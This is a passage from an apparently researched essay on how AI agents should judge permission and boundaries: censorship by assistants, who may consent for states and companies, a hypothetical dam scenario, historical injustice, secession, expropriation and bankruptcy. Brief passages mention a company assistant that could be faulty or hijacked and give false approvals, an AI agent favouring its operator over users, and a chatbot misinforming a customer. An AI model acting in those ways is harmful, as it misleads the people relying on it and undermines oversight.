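But that support is hard to verify where criticizing the law is a crime, and Kolt and colleagues claim legitimacy mainly for law that people can openly contest. Censorship can also go deeper in an assistant than in a search engine, because the assistant could leave a fact out of every essay, summary and translation it produces. A government may also ban notices telling users that content has been withheld. And once engineers have built a filter for one government, the company can no longer tell other governments that building one is impossible.

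Google opened a censored search site in China in 2006 and told users when it had removed results. In 2010, after a hacking attack that it traced to China, it stopped censoring and sent users to its Hong Kong site, which the authorities later blocked. The notices did not loosen the censorship in those four years, but the search engines that remained for Chinese users were no freer.

Adapting to local law seems defensible when the assistant withholds an answer and tells the user it is doing so, because she can then look elsewhere. It isn't defensible to state the government's version as fact, which gives her no reason to look elsewhere, or to report who asked, which would be much like compiling the ministry's list of protesters. An assistant should also keep giving information that protects lives, such as how to treat an overdose, even where the law forbids it.

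Somebody still has to decide which laws go too far. OpenAI said in March 2026 that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one its models should pursue on their own, which leaves the decision to the company. A company's decision is easier to inspect than a new judgement in each conversation, but companies have interests too. Albergotti reported that an Emirati investment company backed by G42 had bought shares in OpenAI four months earlier.

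### The dam

If the city's agent followed OpenAI's October 2025 rules, it would have to stay within the tasks the city had agreed to, even if going further seemed to be in the city's interest. Those tasks include reading the water level but not moving the gates, so the agent would have to ask a city official to widen its task and leave the gates shut if nobody answered. The official's approval would satisfy the rule about agreed tasks, but the agent would still not have the company's consent.

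The research on location also matters for whom the agent calls. The data link's network address may point to the capital where the company registered it, so the agent can't use it to work out who polices the valley. If the company's messages are in the language of one claimant state, a model like those that Wang and Suresh tested might assume that state's law applies without saying so. The city should give the agent the emergency numbers and dam laws of both states before the rains start.

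## Who can give permission on behalf of a state or a firm

A state or a company can give permission only through someone who speaks for it, and the law has fairly detailed rules about who that is. Many of these rules exist to protect outsiders, who usually can't see how the people inside reached a decision or whether they followed internal rules.

### The offices that bind a state

Under Article 7 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit their state to a treaty without showing proof of authority. Most other people need a document from their government, called full powers. If someone without authority signs a treaty, the signature has no legal effect unless the state confirms it afterwards.

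Officials authorised to make treaties can bind the state even when doing so breaks its own law. Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an exception only if the breach concerned a rule of fundamental importance and would have been obvious to any state acting in good faith. In 1975 the heads of state of Cameroon and Nigeria signed a declaration about their maritime boundary. Nigeria later argued that its leader had needed the approval of the country's Supreme Military Council. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2002, partly because states have no general duty to keep up with each other's constitutions. An AI could easily keep up with them, so it would have less excuse for overlooking such a limit. How Articles 7 and 46 fit together is still unsettled, according to the paper *Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*.

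States often give permission without a treaty, as when one lets another's police question a witness. Under Article 20 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, valid consent makes such an act lawful towards the consenting state, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. Permission for airliners to cross a country, for example, doesn't cover planes carrying troops. The official who consents must also have authority over the matter. An ambassador can let the host country's police into the embassy, but usually can't agree to a military base. Fraud, bribery or coercion can invalidate consent.

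The state must also have actually consented. It isn't enough that it would have agreed if asked, so an AI can't presume a silent government's consent the way a surgeon presumes an unconscious patient's.

However, the conduct of a fairly junior official can count as consent. In 1910 Vinayak Savarkar, an Indian nationalist whom British police were taking to India for trial, escaped from a ship at Marseille. A French gendarme caught him and helped the British guards take him back aboard. France demanded his return, but arbitrators ruled in 1911 that Britain could keep him. Lawyers cite the case as an example of implied consent.

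### Control or legitimacy

Article 7 lists offices but doesn't settle who holds an office when two people claim it. The classic answer comes from a dispute over Costa Rica's government. In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, the secretary of war, overthrew the president. He then won an election by about 61,000 votes to 259 and governed until August 1919. The restored government annulled his contracts, and Britain complained on behalf of two companies.

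In the Tinoco arbitration (*Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)*, 1923), William Howard Taft, the American chief justice, applied the test of effective control. He held that Tinoco's government had represented Costa Rica because it had controlled the country without a rival, even though it had taken power in a coup that broke the constitution. Britain's own refusal to recognize the government was evidence against this, but it didn't outweigh the evidence of control.

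Neither company got what it wanted, however. While the government was collapsing, the Royal Bank of Canada paid Tinoco and his brother $200,000 of public money, half of it as four years' advance salary and expenses for the brother as minister to Italy. Taft found that the bank should have realized the money was for personal use, and left it only a mortgage on the brother's estate. The oil company lost its concession because only one chamber of Congress had approved the tax exemptions in it, though Tinoco's own constitution required approval by the whole Congress. So even when a government is in full control, anyone dealing with it has to check what the official may approve and whose interests the deal serves.

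Two invitations to foreign troops show the limits of the control test. Viktor Yanukovych fled Kyiv in February 2014 after months of protests, and Ukraine's parliament voted to remove him as president. On 3 March Russia's ambassador showed the UN Security Council a letter in which Yanukovych asked Russia to send troops. In The Gambia, Adama Barrow won the December 2016 election, but Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled for 22 years, refused to leave. Barrow took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Senegal on 19 January 2017 and asked for help. West African troops crossed the border that day, and Jammeh left two days later with almost no fighting.

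Neither Yanukovych nor Barrow controlled his country, so both invitations fail the control test. Most governments rejected Yanukovych's invitation but accepted Barrow's. The Security Council had endorsed Barrow as president, though it had not authorized force. A test of democratic legitimacy, under which the winner of a fair election speaks for the state, explains why governments accepted his invitation. Under the control test, Jammeh could have kept the right to refuse outside help by holding on to power after losing the election.

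The legitimacy test is less useful for Ukraine, because Yanukovych had won an election in 2010 that observers judged fair. The 328 votes to remove him also fell ten short of the number the constitution required for impeachment. Russia's argument is weak mainly because Ukraine's constitution required parliament's approval for foreign troops to enter, Russian soldiers had seized Crimea's parliament before Yanukovych wrote his letter, and a request to restore order doesn't cover an annexation.

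Venezuela left the American Convention on Human Rights in 2013. In 2019 Juan Guaidó, the head of its elected parliament, acted as interim president to rejoin it retroactively, although Nicolás Maduro still controlled the country. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted this in August 2025, so it could judge abuses committed between the withdrawal and the return. OpenGlobalRights' *Beyond withdrawal* interprets the ruling as putting legitimacy above control. Briceño, Dávila and colleagues, who represented the victims, give a narrower explanation in *The Jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights over Venezuela*. They say the court relied on the Organization of American States' recognition of Guaidó's government. Recognition is easier for an outsider to check than legitimacy, but relying on it lets other governments decide who speaks for a country.

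Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice-president, took over Venezuela after American forces seized him. In May 2026 she defended the country's claim to Guyana's Essequibo region at the International Court of Justice (MercoPress' *Delcy Rodríguez defends Essequibo claim at The Hague* (2026)). Human Rights Foundation's *Delcy Rodríguez’s Trip to the Hague Took Her to the Wrong Court* (2026) objected that she was an illegitimate ruler. The legitimacy test would probably favour Edmundo González, whose party published tallies showing that he had won the 2024 election. But he was in exile in Spain, and no ministry took his orders.

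The control test could also treat coerced consent as valid. According to the University of Navarra's *States as protectors and violators of human rights*, President Trump said the United States would "run the country" until a transition, and suggested that it would work with Rodríguez. If she signed a treaty giving the United States rights over Venezuelan oil, the control test would treat her signature as Venezuela's consent. But Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state obtained it through the unlawful threat or use of force. The Institute of International Law's *Challenges to the International Legal Order Following the Military Operation in Venezuela* (2026) condemned the American raid as unlawful, but added that this did not legitimize the Venezuelan authorities.

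Neither test shows who could give permission on behalf of Yemen in December 2025. That month Rashad al-Alimi, chairman of the council that serves as the country's recognized presidency, cancelled a defence agreement with the United Arab Emirates and ordered Emirati forces out. Four of the council's eight members called his measures illegal, according to Yemen Monitor's *Pro-UAE Bloc in Presidential Council Rejects President Al-Alimi’s Decisions*. Nobody had elected the council. The Houthis held the capital, and separatists with Emirati backing had taken most of the south (Long War Journal's *UAE forces to depart Yemen after Saudi demands, strikes* (2025)).

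Foreign troops who leave on a doubtful order can return if the order proves invalid, but troops who enter on a doubtful invitation may do irreversible harm. An AI could likewise require more proof of permission than of a refusal or an order to stop, except where stopping is itself dangerous, as at a waterworks. For repairs and other routine matters, it could deal with whoever is in control. For the use of force, or the transfer of land or oil, it should require permission from a government that has both control and a good claim to represent the people, or at least from one that the relevant international body has recognized.

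### Peoples within a state

A government can pass both tests and still not have the right to speak for everybody in its territory. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007 by 144 votes to 4, relies on free, prior and informed consent. The Indigenous people concerned must be under no pressure, decide before the project begins, and have the facts in a form they can understand. They act through representatives chosen by their own procedures.

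The dispute over whether indigenous peoples have a veto comes partly from the wording of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Article 10 forbids moving them off their land without their consent, and Article 29 forbids storing hazardous materials there without it. For mines, dams and similar projects, Article 32 requires governments to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent. Canada's government, among others, takes this to mean that governments may go ahead without it. In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous peoples, denied that there was a general veto but thought that the more a project affects a people, the stronger the presumption that it needs their agreement. In *Saramaka v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court had already required consent for large projects with a major impact.

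Opponents of a veto say that a few hundred people could block a power line that millions need. Supporters reply that if a people can't refuse, nobody is really asking for its permission. A government that overrides a refusal therefore can't claim to have consent, though the reply doesn't prove that it may never override one. An AI that writes the project's report shouldn't describe a consultation as an agreement.

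It can also be unclear who speaks for the people. The company building the Coastal GasLink pipeline in British Columbia had agreements with all 20 elected First Nation councils along the route. But hereditary chiefs of the Wet'suwet'en, who claim authority over the wider territory outside the reserves, opposed the pipeline, and protests in their support blocked railways across Canada in 2020. An AI that consulted only the elected councils would have missed the chiefs' opposition.

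### Authority inside a firm

An employee has actual authority to do what the company has told them to do and whatever they reasonably understand the task to require. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone told to send a document by overnight mail for up to 100 dollars. They may choose the courier, and may pay 95 dollars for a more reliable one even if another costs 75. If they spend 150, they have exceeded their authority and may owe the company the extra 50.

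Apparent authority is the authority that a company leads outsiders to believe somebody has. An employee can't create it just by claiming it. In *Freeman & Lockyer v. Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a director ran a property company as if he were its managing director, although the board had never appointed him to that post. He hired architects, and the company refused to pay them. The English Court of Appeal made it pay because the board had known what he was doing and had let him carry on.

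Directors normally decide together as a board, and the company's constitution may limit their powers. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, a company generally can't use such limits against an outsider who deals with it in good faith. Similarly, under Article 47 of the Vienna Convention, a state can't rely on a limit to its representative's authority that it never told the other side about. Some decisions need the shareholders' approval. In Britain these usually include a sale between the company and one of its directors if the property is worth more than £100,000. In Delaware, where many American companies register, they include a merger or the sale of substantially all the company's assets.

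Apparent authority determines who bears the loss when somebody has misled a reasonable outsider. It doesn't show that anyone with the right to permit the act actually permitted it. The architects deserved their fee, but if the director had told builders to demolish the company's house, a court could only have decided who paid for the loss. An AI should therefore check for actual authority before doing something it can't reverse, even if the law would protect it or its user for trusting appearances.

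The same applies when the permission comes from an AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. So a company may have to pay for what its AI promises, even if nobody at the company decided to make the promise. Riedl and Desai add that a human agent who exceeds their authority can face penalties, while software can't. An AI agent may also favour the company that runs it over the user it is supposed to serve, and outsiders may not know who it is acting for.

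Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, when an AI passes on an approval it had no authority to grant, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved. Claude should also check important approvals against other information. This matters more in long chains of AIs. If each AI passes on the terms of a permission correctly 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, the terms are still correct after five handovers only about 90 percent of the time.

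### Why nobody has formalized collective consent

Critch's boundary protocols are procedures by which parties open their boundaries to each other. Before an AI could apply them to states and firms, they would need a current record of who holds each office, what each office may permit, and what only the members themselves can permit. They would also need a voting rule for boards and councils, a way to confirm that a message is genuine, and limits on what each permission covers and how long it lasts. Finally, they would need rules for withdrawing permission and for cases where two people claim the same office.

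Dalrymple likes the idea but doesn't see how to work out its mathematics. One difficulty is that Critch's measure of infiltration concerns the route by which influence enters. A forged order and a genuine one can arrive by the same proper channel in the same words, so infiltration is zero for both. They differ in whether the sender holds an office, which depends on rules people have made.

A group may also have no single decision to detect. The dam company's directors, for example, voted against closing the dam even though each reason for closing it had majority support. Whether the company consents to closing the dam depends on whether its rules count votes on the reasons or on the conclusion.

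In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple calls the present formalism inadequate because it assumes one clock for the whole world. He would prefer to record only the causal order of events, which would suit permissions better. Suppose a president dismisses a minister at noon and a foreign ambassador relies on the minister's word five minutes later. If the news could not yet have reached the ambassador, he acted in good faith.

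### The dam

If somebody finally answers the city's agent, the agent should first work out the latest time at which opening the gates would still save the city, say four in the morning, because it can use the hours before then to check any permission it gets.

At one o'clock a trainee on the company's night shift tells the agent to go ahead with opening the dam's gates. The agent should ask what his job allows him to do and who can order a release under the dam's emergency plan. If he is allowed to operate the gates, he can open them himself, so the agent doesn't need to. If he isn't, he can't authorize the agent to do it either, but he can wake the duty manager and may know whether moving the gates would break the dam.

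At two o'clock, the water minister of one of the states claiming the valley sends a signed letter of permission. The signature may prove that he wrote it, but not that he is still in office. The agent checks the government's official gazette, phones the ministry, and learns that the president dismissed him the previous evening. It should now ask his replacement for permission. If the former minister insists that his dismissal was illegal, the agent needn't settle the dispute as long as he and his replacement both agree, since the permission is then valid whichever of them is minister. Even then, it covers only that state's claim to the valley, so the agent still needs permission from the other state and the company.

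At three o'clock, the company's AI assistant replies that permission is granted. The agent should ask who made the decision and call that person to confirm it, using a phone number from another source because a faulty or hijacked assistant could also supply a false number. The assistant could give the company's permission only if the company had put it in charge of the gates, in which case it could open them itself.

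The agent should wait as long as a check can still finish before four. If by then it has only the trainee's word and the assistant's, it doesn't have the company's consent. In that case, it should tell the city's official exactly what each of them said. If the official then orders the gates open, the official would have to rely on necessity.

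## Whether protecting boundaries preserves injustice, and how boundaries are lawfully changed

Under the law, permission depends on who holds an office or title today, and mostly not on how the state or owner acquired the land. A great deal of land changed hands through conquest or theft. An AI that refuses anyone without the current holder's consent protects what the conquerors took, for the benefit of whoever has since inherited or bought it. The descendants of the dispossessed would also need those people's permission.

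Even Robert Nozick, who defends very strict property rights, accepts much of this. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, he argues that a holding is just only if its history is just, and he includes a principle for correcting past wrongs. He admits that nobody can apply this principle in detail without far better historical records, which leaves most actual holdings in doubt. He suggests that each society may need a rule of thumb instead. One that he tentatively offers is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, because the descendants of victims are most likely to be in it. Until somebody has worked out what correction requires, he says, his theory can't be used to condemn a particular scheme of transfer payments, unless the scheme clearly couldn't be justified as a correction of past injustice.

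Borders may be in the same position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes how the philosopher Ralf Bader extends the principle to political institutions. On his view, justice requires replacing institutions that grew out of rights violations with the ones that would have arisen without those violations.

Thomas Pogge makes a related charge about the present in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002). People who buy goods from a gang that overpowered a warehouse's guards don't become the owners, but people who buy a country's oil from a gang that overpowered its government do, and courts around the world will protect their purchase. Pogge calls this the international resource privilege. He thinks it encourages coups, because whoever takes power can use the oil to pay soldiers. An AI buying for an oil trader would complete the sale if it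 dealt with anyone in effective control of the country. It could insist on a seller with a good claim to represent the people, but then the sale might fall through, and the country's hospitals might lose money as well as its dictator.

### Borders inherited from empires

France created the colony of Upper Volta in 1919, abolished it in 1932 and divided its districts among the neighbouring colonies. In 1947 it restored the colony with its 1932 boundaries. In 1960 Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, became independent, and a line that had separated two French administrations became its international border with Mali. The two countries fought over part of it, the Agacher Strip, in 1974 and again in 1985, when their case was before a chamber of the International Court of Justice.

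In a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali, a chamber of the International Court of Justice (1986) applied the principle of *uti possidetis*, Latin for "as you possess". Under this principle, new states keep the boundaries they had at independence, even if those only divided the districts of one empire. The chamber said the principle "stops the clock, but does not put back the hands". Its purpose is to keep new states from fighting each other over frontiers once the colonial power leaves. The chamber conceded that this seems to conflict outright with peoples' right to self-determination, but answered that African states had deliberately chosen stability, most explicitly at a 1964 summit in Cairo. Both countries accepted the judgment, and a joint commission then marked the border, according to Sovereign Limits' *Burkina Faso–Mali*.

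Governments made the choice in Cairo, and their leaders had reasons of their own to fear a redrawn map. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou (2011), in *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa*, a working paper they later revised, measured how the inherited borders affected the peoples they divided. They laid today's borders over the anthropologist George Peter Murdock's map of African homelands in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Of 825 homelands, 229 had at least a tenth of their area across a border. They then compared political violence in split and unsplit homelands from 1997 to 2013, using 64,650 incidents with a known location. They controlled for the country, so that a violent country with many split peoples would not distort the result.

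The comparison would mislead if the Europeans had tended to split peoples who were already prone to conflict. The split and unsplit homelands were alike in soil, disease, minerals and earlier wars, but the split ones were larger and somewhat more likely to contain a big lake.

Split homelands had about 57 percent more violent incidents than unsplit ones, although the figure in the paper's introduction is nearer 40 percent. They were also 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to have had at least one incident. Violence spread to neighbouring homelands, since a homeland with half its neighbours split had roughly 30 percent more incidents than one with no split neighbours. Most of the difference between split and unsplit homelands came from fighting between governments and rebels, and the armies of neighbouring countries intervened more often in split homelands. Riots and protests were no more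 common there. In Senegal, two split homelands in the south hold 6 percent of the population but had 74 percent of the 1,210 recorded conflict deaths.

The American Economic Association's *Are colonial-era borders drawn by Europeans holding Africa back?* (2016) cautions that this evidence does not prove that every border was drawn at random. It is still good evidence that the borders did harm, but much weaker evidence for moving them now. Somalia, one of two countries that rejected the inherited borders, invaded Ethiopia in 1977 to take the Somali-inhabited Ogaden. The war killed many thousands of people and left the border unchanged.

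Michalopoulos and Papaioannou also mention that African chiefs offered little resistance to the colonial borders at first, because people could still cross them freely. The border between Dahomey and Nigeria divided the Yoruba people, but a king of Ketu, one of their kingdoms, said that it separated the English and the French, not the Yoruba. How much harm a bad border does depends partly on how strictly it is guarded.

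### Enforcement without gaps

Unjust rules have often given way because people broke them and officials didn't, or couldn't, stop it. On 1 February 1960, four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in a Woolworth's in Greensboro, North Carolina, and stayed until closing time without being served. Ordinary property law allowed the store to refuse them. Hundreds of others joined the protest, and by the end of July the counter served everybody. In 1841, Congress let many squatters who had settled illegally on federal land in the American West buy it cheaply. The legal scholars Eduardo Peñalver and Sonia Katyal argue in *Property Outlaws* (2010) that lawbreakers like these have repeatedly shown legislators where property law needed to change.

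Such lawbreaking takes time to work, since other people have to see the rule broken and change their minds about it. An AI that controlled the doors and recognized the students outside could have kept them out, preventing the sit-in before anyone else could join it.

The American fugitive slave laws are a severe test for respecting boundaries, because they involved both property and state borders. The Constitution required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery in another state. Under an 1850 act, a federal commissioner decided each claim without a jury, and the person claimed could not testify. The commissioner earned ten dollars for returning the person to slavery and five for refusing. Anyone who helped a fugitive risked six months in prison and a fine of 1,000 dollars.

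People defied the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 from the start. In February 1851 a crowd of Black Bostonians carried Shadrach Minkins out of a courtroom, and he reached Canada. Several states forbade their officials to help enforce it. The census recorded 1,011 escapes in the year to June 1850 and 803 in the year to June 1860, which suggests around 9,000 over the decade. The historian Stanley Campbell found records of only about 330 cases under the act in that decade. Both totals are rough, and slaveholders caught many people before they reached a free state. But most of those who settled in the North stayed free, because searching for them was slow and expensive.

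An AI with access to photographs, payrolls and travel records could have found most fugitives from slavery within days, and unlike a constable, it could not have chosen to let them go. Kolt and colleagues would have AI systems refuse to carry out laws that support slavery, which would prevent this today. But the people who write such exceptions share the morals of their time. Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act in 1850 and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1859, so a law-following AI built in that decade might well have had no exception for slavery.

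The history is mixed, however. Resistance freed thousands of people, but ending slavery took a civil war, and South Carolina listed the northern refusal to return fugitives among its reasons for leaving the Union. After the war, weak enforcement protected white mobs, who lynched more than 4,000 Black people between 1877 and 1950 and were seldom arrested. Many of the squatters whom Congress rewarded in 1841 were on land that Native American peoples had only recently lost. Gaps in enforcement favour whoever local officials sympathize with, sometimes including mobs.

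The test does support a distinction between respecting a boundary and enforcing it against others. An AI can refuse to trespass without searching for trespassers. Developers could keep some of the old friction in enforcement by letting an AI act on an owner's complaint but not search for violations unasked, and by leaving each eviction or arrest to a person who can refuse. They would need an exception for violence, because the people the mobs attacked had too little enforcement.

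Friction is hardest to preserve in proposals like Neyman's night-watchman, which would stop every invasion. A ban on conquest has obvious benefits, but it would also make present borders permanent unless some other way of changing them works. Neyman does not want the watchman to entrench the powers that built it, which would make their position harder to change whether or not it is just. Patell and Guest face the same tension with their sovereignty clause, which reassures rivals more if it is harder to delete. They suggest public procedures for changing a model specification, and audits if anyone removes the guarantee, so that the clause could still be changed, but only publicly.

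### Whether old wrongs still bind

Jeremy Waldron replies to the objection by arguing that later circumstances can supersede an injustice. In his example, desert groups each have a waterhole, and one group forces its way into another's. Later a drought dries up every hole except that one. The intruders had no right to use it when they arrived, but now they have a right to share it because they would otherwise die. *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* (Harrison 2021) recounts how Waldron applies the idea to land that settlers took from aboriginal peoples, above all Māori land in New Zealand, where he comes from. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron later considered what it means for Palestinian refugees' claim to return and for Israeli settlements.

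*Against Supersession* (2015) sets out two further arguments by Waldron. The first is that nobody can verify what would have happened without the injustice, so nobody knows what would put the victims' descendants in the position they should have been in. The second is that entitlements fade, because a claim to land depends largely on having built a life around it, and people who lost it generations ago have had to build their lives around something else.

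These arguments support landowners less than they might hope. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, finds that Waldron shows only that an unjust distribution can become just in limited circumstances, and doubts that colonization in Australia met them. Waldron wrote that supersession doesn't always happen, in a passage that Christie quotes in *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*. Even the intruders at the waterhole gain only a right to share, which might end when the rain returns. The drought is a better analogy for a city of five million people on taken land than for a single family's vast cattle ranch. The thesis also gives a conqueror a reason to move in settlers quickly, to change the circumstances in his favour.

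Even if time doesn't settle the matter, it is dangerous for an AI to judge each title for itself, as Alsace shows. France seized Strasbourg in 1681, Germany took the region in 1871, France recovered it after the First World War, Germany took it again in 1940, and France got it back at the end of the Second World War. An AI that undid the latest wrongful seizure would leave Alsace French. One that undid the first would have to return Strasbourg to the Holy Roman Empire, which no longer exists. The outcome depends largely on the starting date, which somebody has to choose.

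Governments planning a conquest usually claim that the land was once theirs. Three days before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin told Russians that the Bolsheviks had created modern Ukraine out of Russian land. An AI willing to take back territory on historical grounds would be useful to such governments if they could persuade it or train it to accept their claims.

When apartheid ended, South Africa's parliament set a cut-off date for land claims. People could claim back land that they or their ancestors had lost under racially discriminatory laws since 19 June 1913, when the Natives Land Act confined Black South Africans to a small part of the country. They filed about 80,000 claims by the deadline at the end of 1998. The 1913 date excludes most of the colonial conquest, and many South Africans think that unfair. But they know who chose it and can campaign to change it, which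 nobody could do if the date were hidden in an AI's training.

This suggests a better reply to the objection: an AI could protect the procedures people use to change boundaries, and protect each boundary only until one of those procedures changes it. The strength of this reply depends on how well the procedures work.

### Leaving a state

In October 1995 Quebec voted against becoming sovereign by a margin of 54,288 votes out of more than 4.6 million. The Canadian government then asked the Supreme Court whether the province could leave by its own decision. In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998) the Court ruled that it could not, under either Canadian or international law. It added that if a clear majority of Quebecers answered a clear question in favour of leaving, the rest of Canada would have a constitutional duty to negotiate. It left politicians to decide what counted as clear. Parliament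 later gave the House of Commons the power to decide whether a question and majority were clear, while Quebec passed a law declaring that half the votes plus one is enough.

The Court said that under international law, colonies and peoples under foreign domination may become independent. It left open whether the same is true of a people whose government shuts it out of political life, and found that Quebec was in neither position.

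Two theories of secession differ on when a region may leave a state. Remedial theorists, such as Allen Buchanan, regard secession as a last resort against serious injustice, including massive human rights violations and wrongful annexation. Plebiscitary theorists, such as Christopher Wellman, think a region may leave for any reason if a majority there wants to and both resulting states could function. Both theories support the independence of the Baltic states, which the Soviet Union annexed in 1940 and which became independent in 1991. Only the plebiscitary theory would have supported Quebec's secession if a majority there had voted for it.

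Buchanan objects that under the plebiscitary theory a rich region could extract favours by threatening to leave, and that governments would avoid giving regions any autonomy for fear that it might lead to secession. Wellman's side can answer that a right to secede only as a remedy for injustice is useless unless someone decides whether an injustice has occurred, and that the accused state usually claims that role. Defenders of the plebiscitary theory must also specify which group's majority counts. A few days before Quebec's 1995 referendum on independence, the Cree of northern Quebec held their own vote, and 96 percent of those voting refused to leave Canada with the province.

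Kosovo declared independence from Serbia on 17 February 2008. In 2010 the International Court of Justice advised, by ten votes to four, that the declaration did not violate international law. The Court reasoned that the duty to respect territorial integrity applies between states and so did not prohibit the declaration. It did not decide whether Kosovo had a right to leave or had become a state. About half the world's governments recognize Kosovo and Serbia does not, so the opinion gives an AI very little guidance on whose police to obey in Pristina.

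Secession is easiest when both sides agree on the process in advance. The British and Scottish governments agreed on the question and the rules before the 2014 Scottish referendum, and 55 percent voted to stay. Sudan's 2005 peace agreement promised the south a referendum, and almost 99 percent voted to leave in 2011.

### Taking property for the public

Expropriation is a state's power to take property without the owner's agreement. Susette Kelo owned a house in New London, Connecticut, in a neighbourhood the city wanted for offices and a hotel next to the drug company Pfizer's new research centre. The American Constitution permits such takings only for "public use" and with just compensation. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that economic development qualified, even though private companies would use the land. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor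 objected that the state could now replace any cheap motel with a luxury hotel. Pfizer announced in 2009 that it would leave, and the cleared land lay empty for years. More than 40 states changed their laws to make such takings harder.

When a state takes a house, compensation is usually the market price, which leaves out any further value the house has to its owner. Nozick saw another problem with allowing people to cross a boundary as long as they pay. If anyone could break an arm and then compensate the victim, everyone would live in fear, including people whose arms are never broken and who therefore receive nothing. Owners near a planned hotel face a milder version of this fear. Limits on the purposes for which a state may take property reduce it, and the *Kelo* decision loosened one of those limits.

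Expropriation can also correct an old theft. A government audit in 2017 found that white South Africans, about 8 percent of the population, owned 72 percent of the farmland held by individuals. Many got it under laws that barred others from buying. In January 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa signed an act to replace the apartheid-era expropriation law. The new act requires the state to try to reach agreement with the owner first. Compensation must be just and equitable, and the act lists cases in which paying nothing may meet that standard, such as when the owner has abandoned the land or holds it only in the hope that its price will rise. An owner who disagrees can go to court.

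The Democratic Alliance, a party in the governing coalition, asked the courts to strike down the act as unconstitutional. President Trump cut American aid to South Africa, partly because of the act. The act's supporters point out that the constitution calls for land reform as well as protecting property. An AI at a land registry doesn't need to take sides in this dispute. It should record a transfer that has gone through the whole procedure and refuse one where an official has skipped the owner's hearing.

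### Failed and merged companies

When a company can't pay its debts, bankruptcy redraws its boundary. Suppose a haulage company fails. It has a depot worth 6 million, mortgaged to a bank, and trucks and cash worth 5 million. It owes 8 million to the bank, 5 million to its suppliers, and 3 million to a cyclist injured by one of its trucks. It also owes half a million in wages, and the bankruptcy proceedings cost another half million.

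The bank takes the 6 million from the depot. Costs and wages come first out of the other 5 million, which leaves 4 million. The bank is still owed 2 million, so it joins the suppliers and the cyclist, and together they claim 10 million. Each gets 40 percent of what they are still owed.

| | Owed (millions) | Receives (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Suppliers | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Cyclist | 3.0 | 1.2 |
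| Staff | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Costs of the proceedings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shareholders | | 0 |

Without these rules the suppliers could have rushed to seize the trucks and cash, and the cyclist, still in hospital, would have got nothing. American law prevents this by forbidding creditors to collect from the moment somebody files for bankruptcy. A court will usually undo a later seizure even if the creditor hadn't heard of the filing, though it reserves penalties for creditors who had. An AI that collects debts could therefore break the law by seizing property that it could lawfully have seized the day before.

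Companies can also merge over the objections of some shareholders. In Delaware, the board and then the holders of most of the shares must approve a merger. Shareholders who vote no still lose their shares, but in many cases they can refuse the price and ask a court for the fair value. This is known as an appraisal right. Michael Dell and an investment firm bought the computer company Dell in 2013 for $13.75 a share, and a judge later put the fair value at $17.62. Delaware's supreme court overturned that valuation in 2017 because the judge had given too little weight to the sale price.

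T. Rowe Price, an investment company that had publicly opposed the Dell deal because the price was too low, lost its appraisal rights when its voting system automatically voted yes on about 31 million shares. It paid its clients about $194 million to compensate for the mistake. A procedure that gives people a say can fail them if software casts their votes and nobody checks them.

### What the procedures have in common

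Secession, expropriation, bankruptcy and merger move very different lines, but when they work well they give the people affected much the same things.

| | Notice | A voice | Compensation | A neutral judge | An end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secession by agreement | A campaign on a known question | A vote, then negotiations | A division of debts and assets | Often none | A date of independence |
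| Expropriation | A written notice to the owner | Objections and a hearing | Market value, or what is just | A court | A date on which ownership passes |
| Bankruptcy | A public filing and letters to creditors | Creditors' claims and votes | A share by rank | A bankruptcy court | The discharge of debts or the company's closure |
| Merger | A notice before the meeting | A shareholder vote | The deal price or an appraisal | A court | A filed certificate of merger |

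Secession has fewer safeguards than other lawful ways of changing boundaries. No court can make a state and a departing region accept its judgment, so the outcome often depends on which other governments recognize the new state. Voters don't always get a say either. Czechoslovakia's politicians agreed to dissolve the country at the end of 1992 without a referendum, though polls suggested that most people opposed it. The separation was peaceful, and they divided much of the federal property two to one, in line with population.

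An AI can check for the five features without relying on a theory of territory or property. If soldiers occupy a valley and hold a referendum two weeks later, an AI can see that the vote provides only one of them, an end, without deciding who deserved the valley. The features don't guarantee a good result, though. New London gave Susette Kelo all five and still took her property for a development that stalled.

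### Knowing that a line has moved

A lawful change often takes effect long after it is announced. South Sudan voted for independence in January 2011 but became independent on 9 July, so Sudan's government remained the lawful authority there for almost six months, although the result was known. In 2002 the International Court of Justice awarded the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon, but Nigerian troops did not leave until 2006 and the handover was not complete until 2008. In those years Cameroon had the title while Nigerian officials ran the schools and police.

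A court may also find that the line was somewhere else all along. The 1986 judgment declared where the border between Burkina Faso and Mali had run since 1960, so a map could turn out to have been wrong for 26 years. The two countries had agreed that nothing either had done in the other's territory since independence changed the line. An AI that issued land titles in a disputed strip should mark them as provisional, because a judgment could cancel them retroactively.

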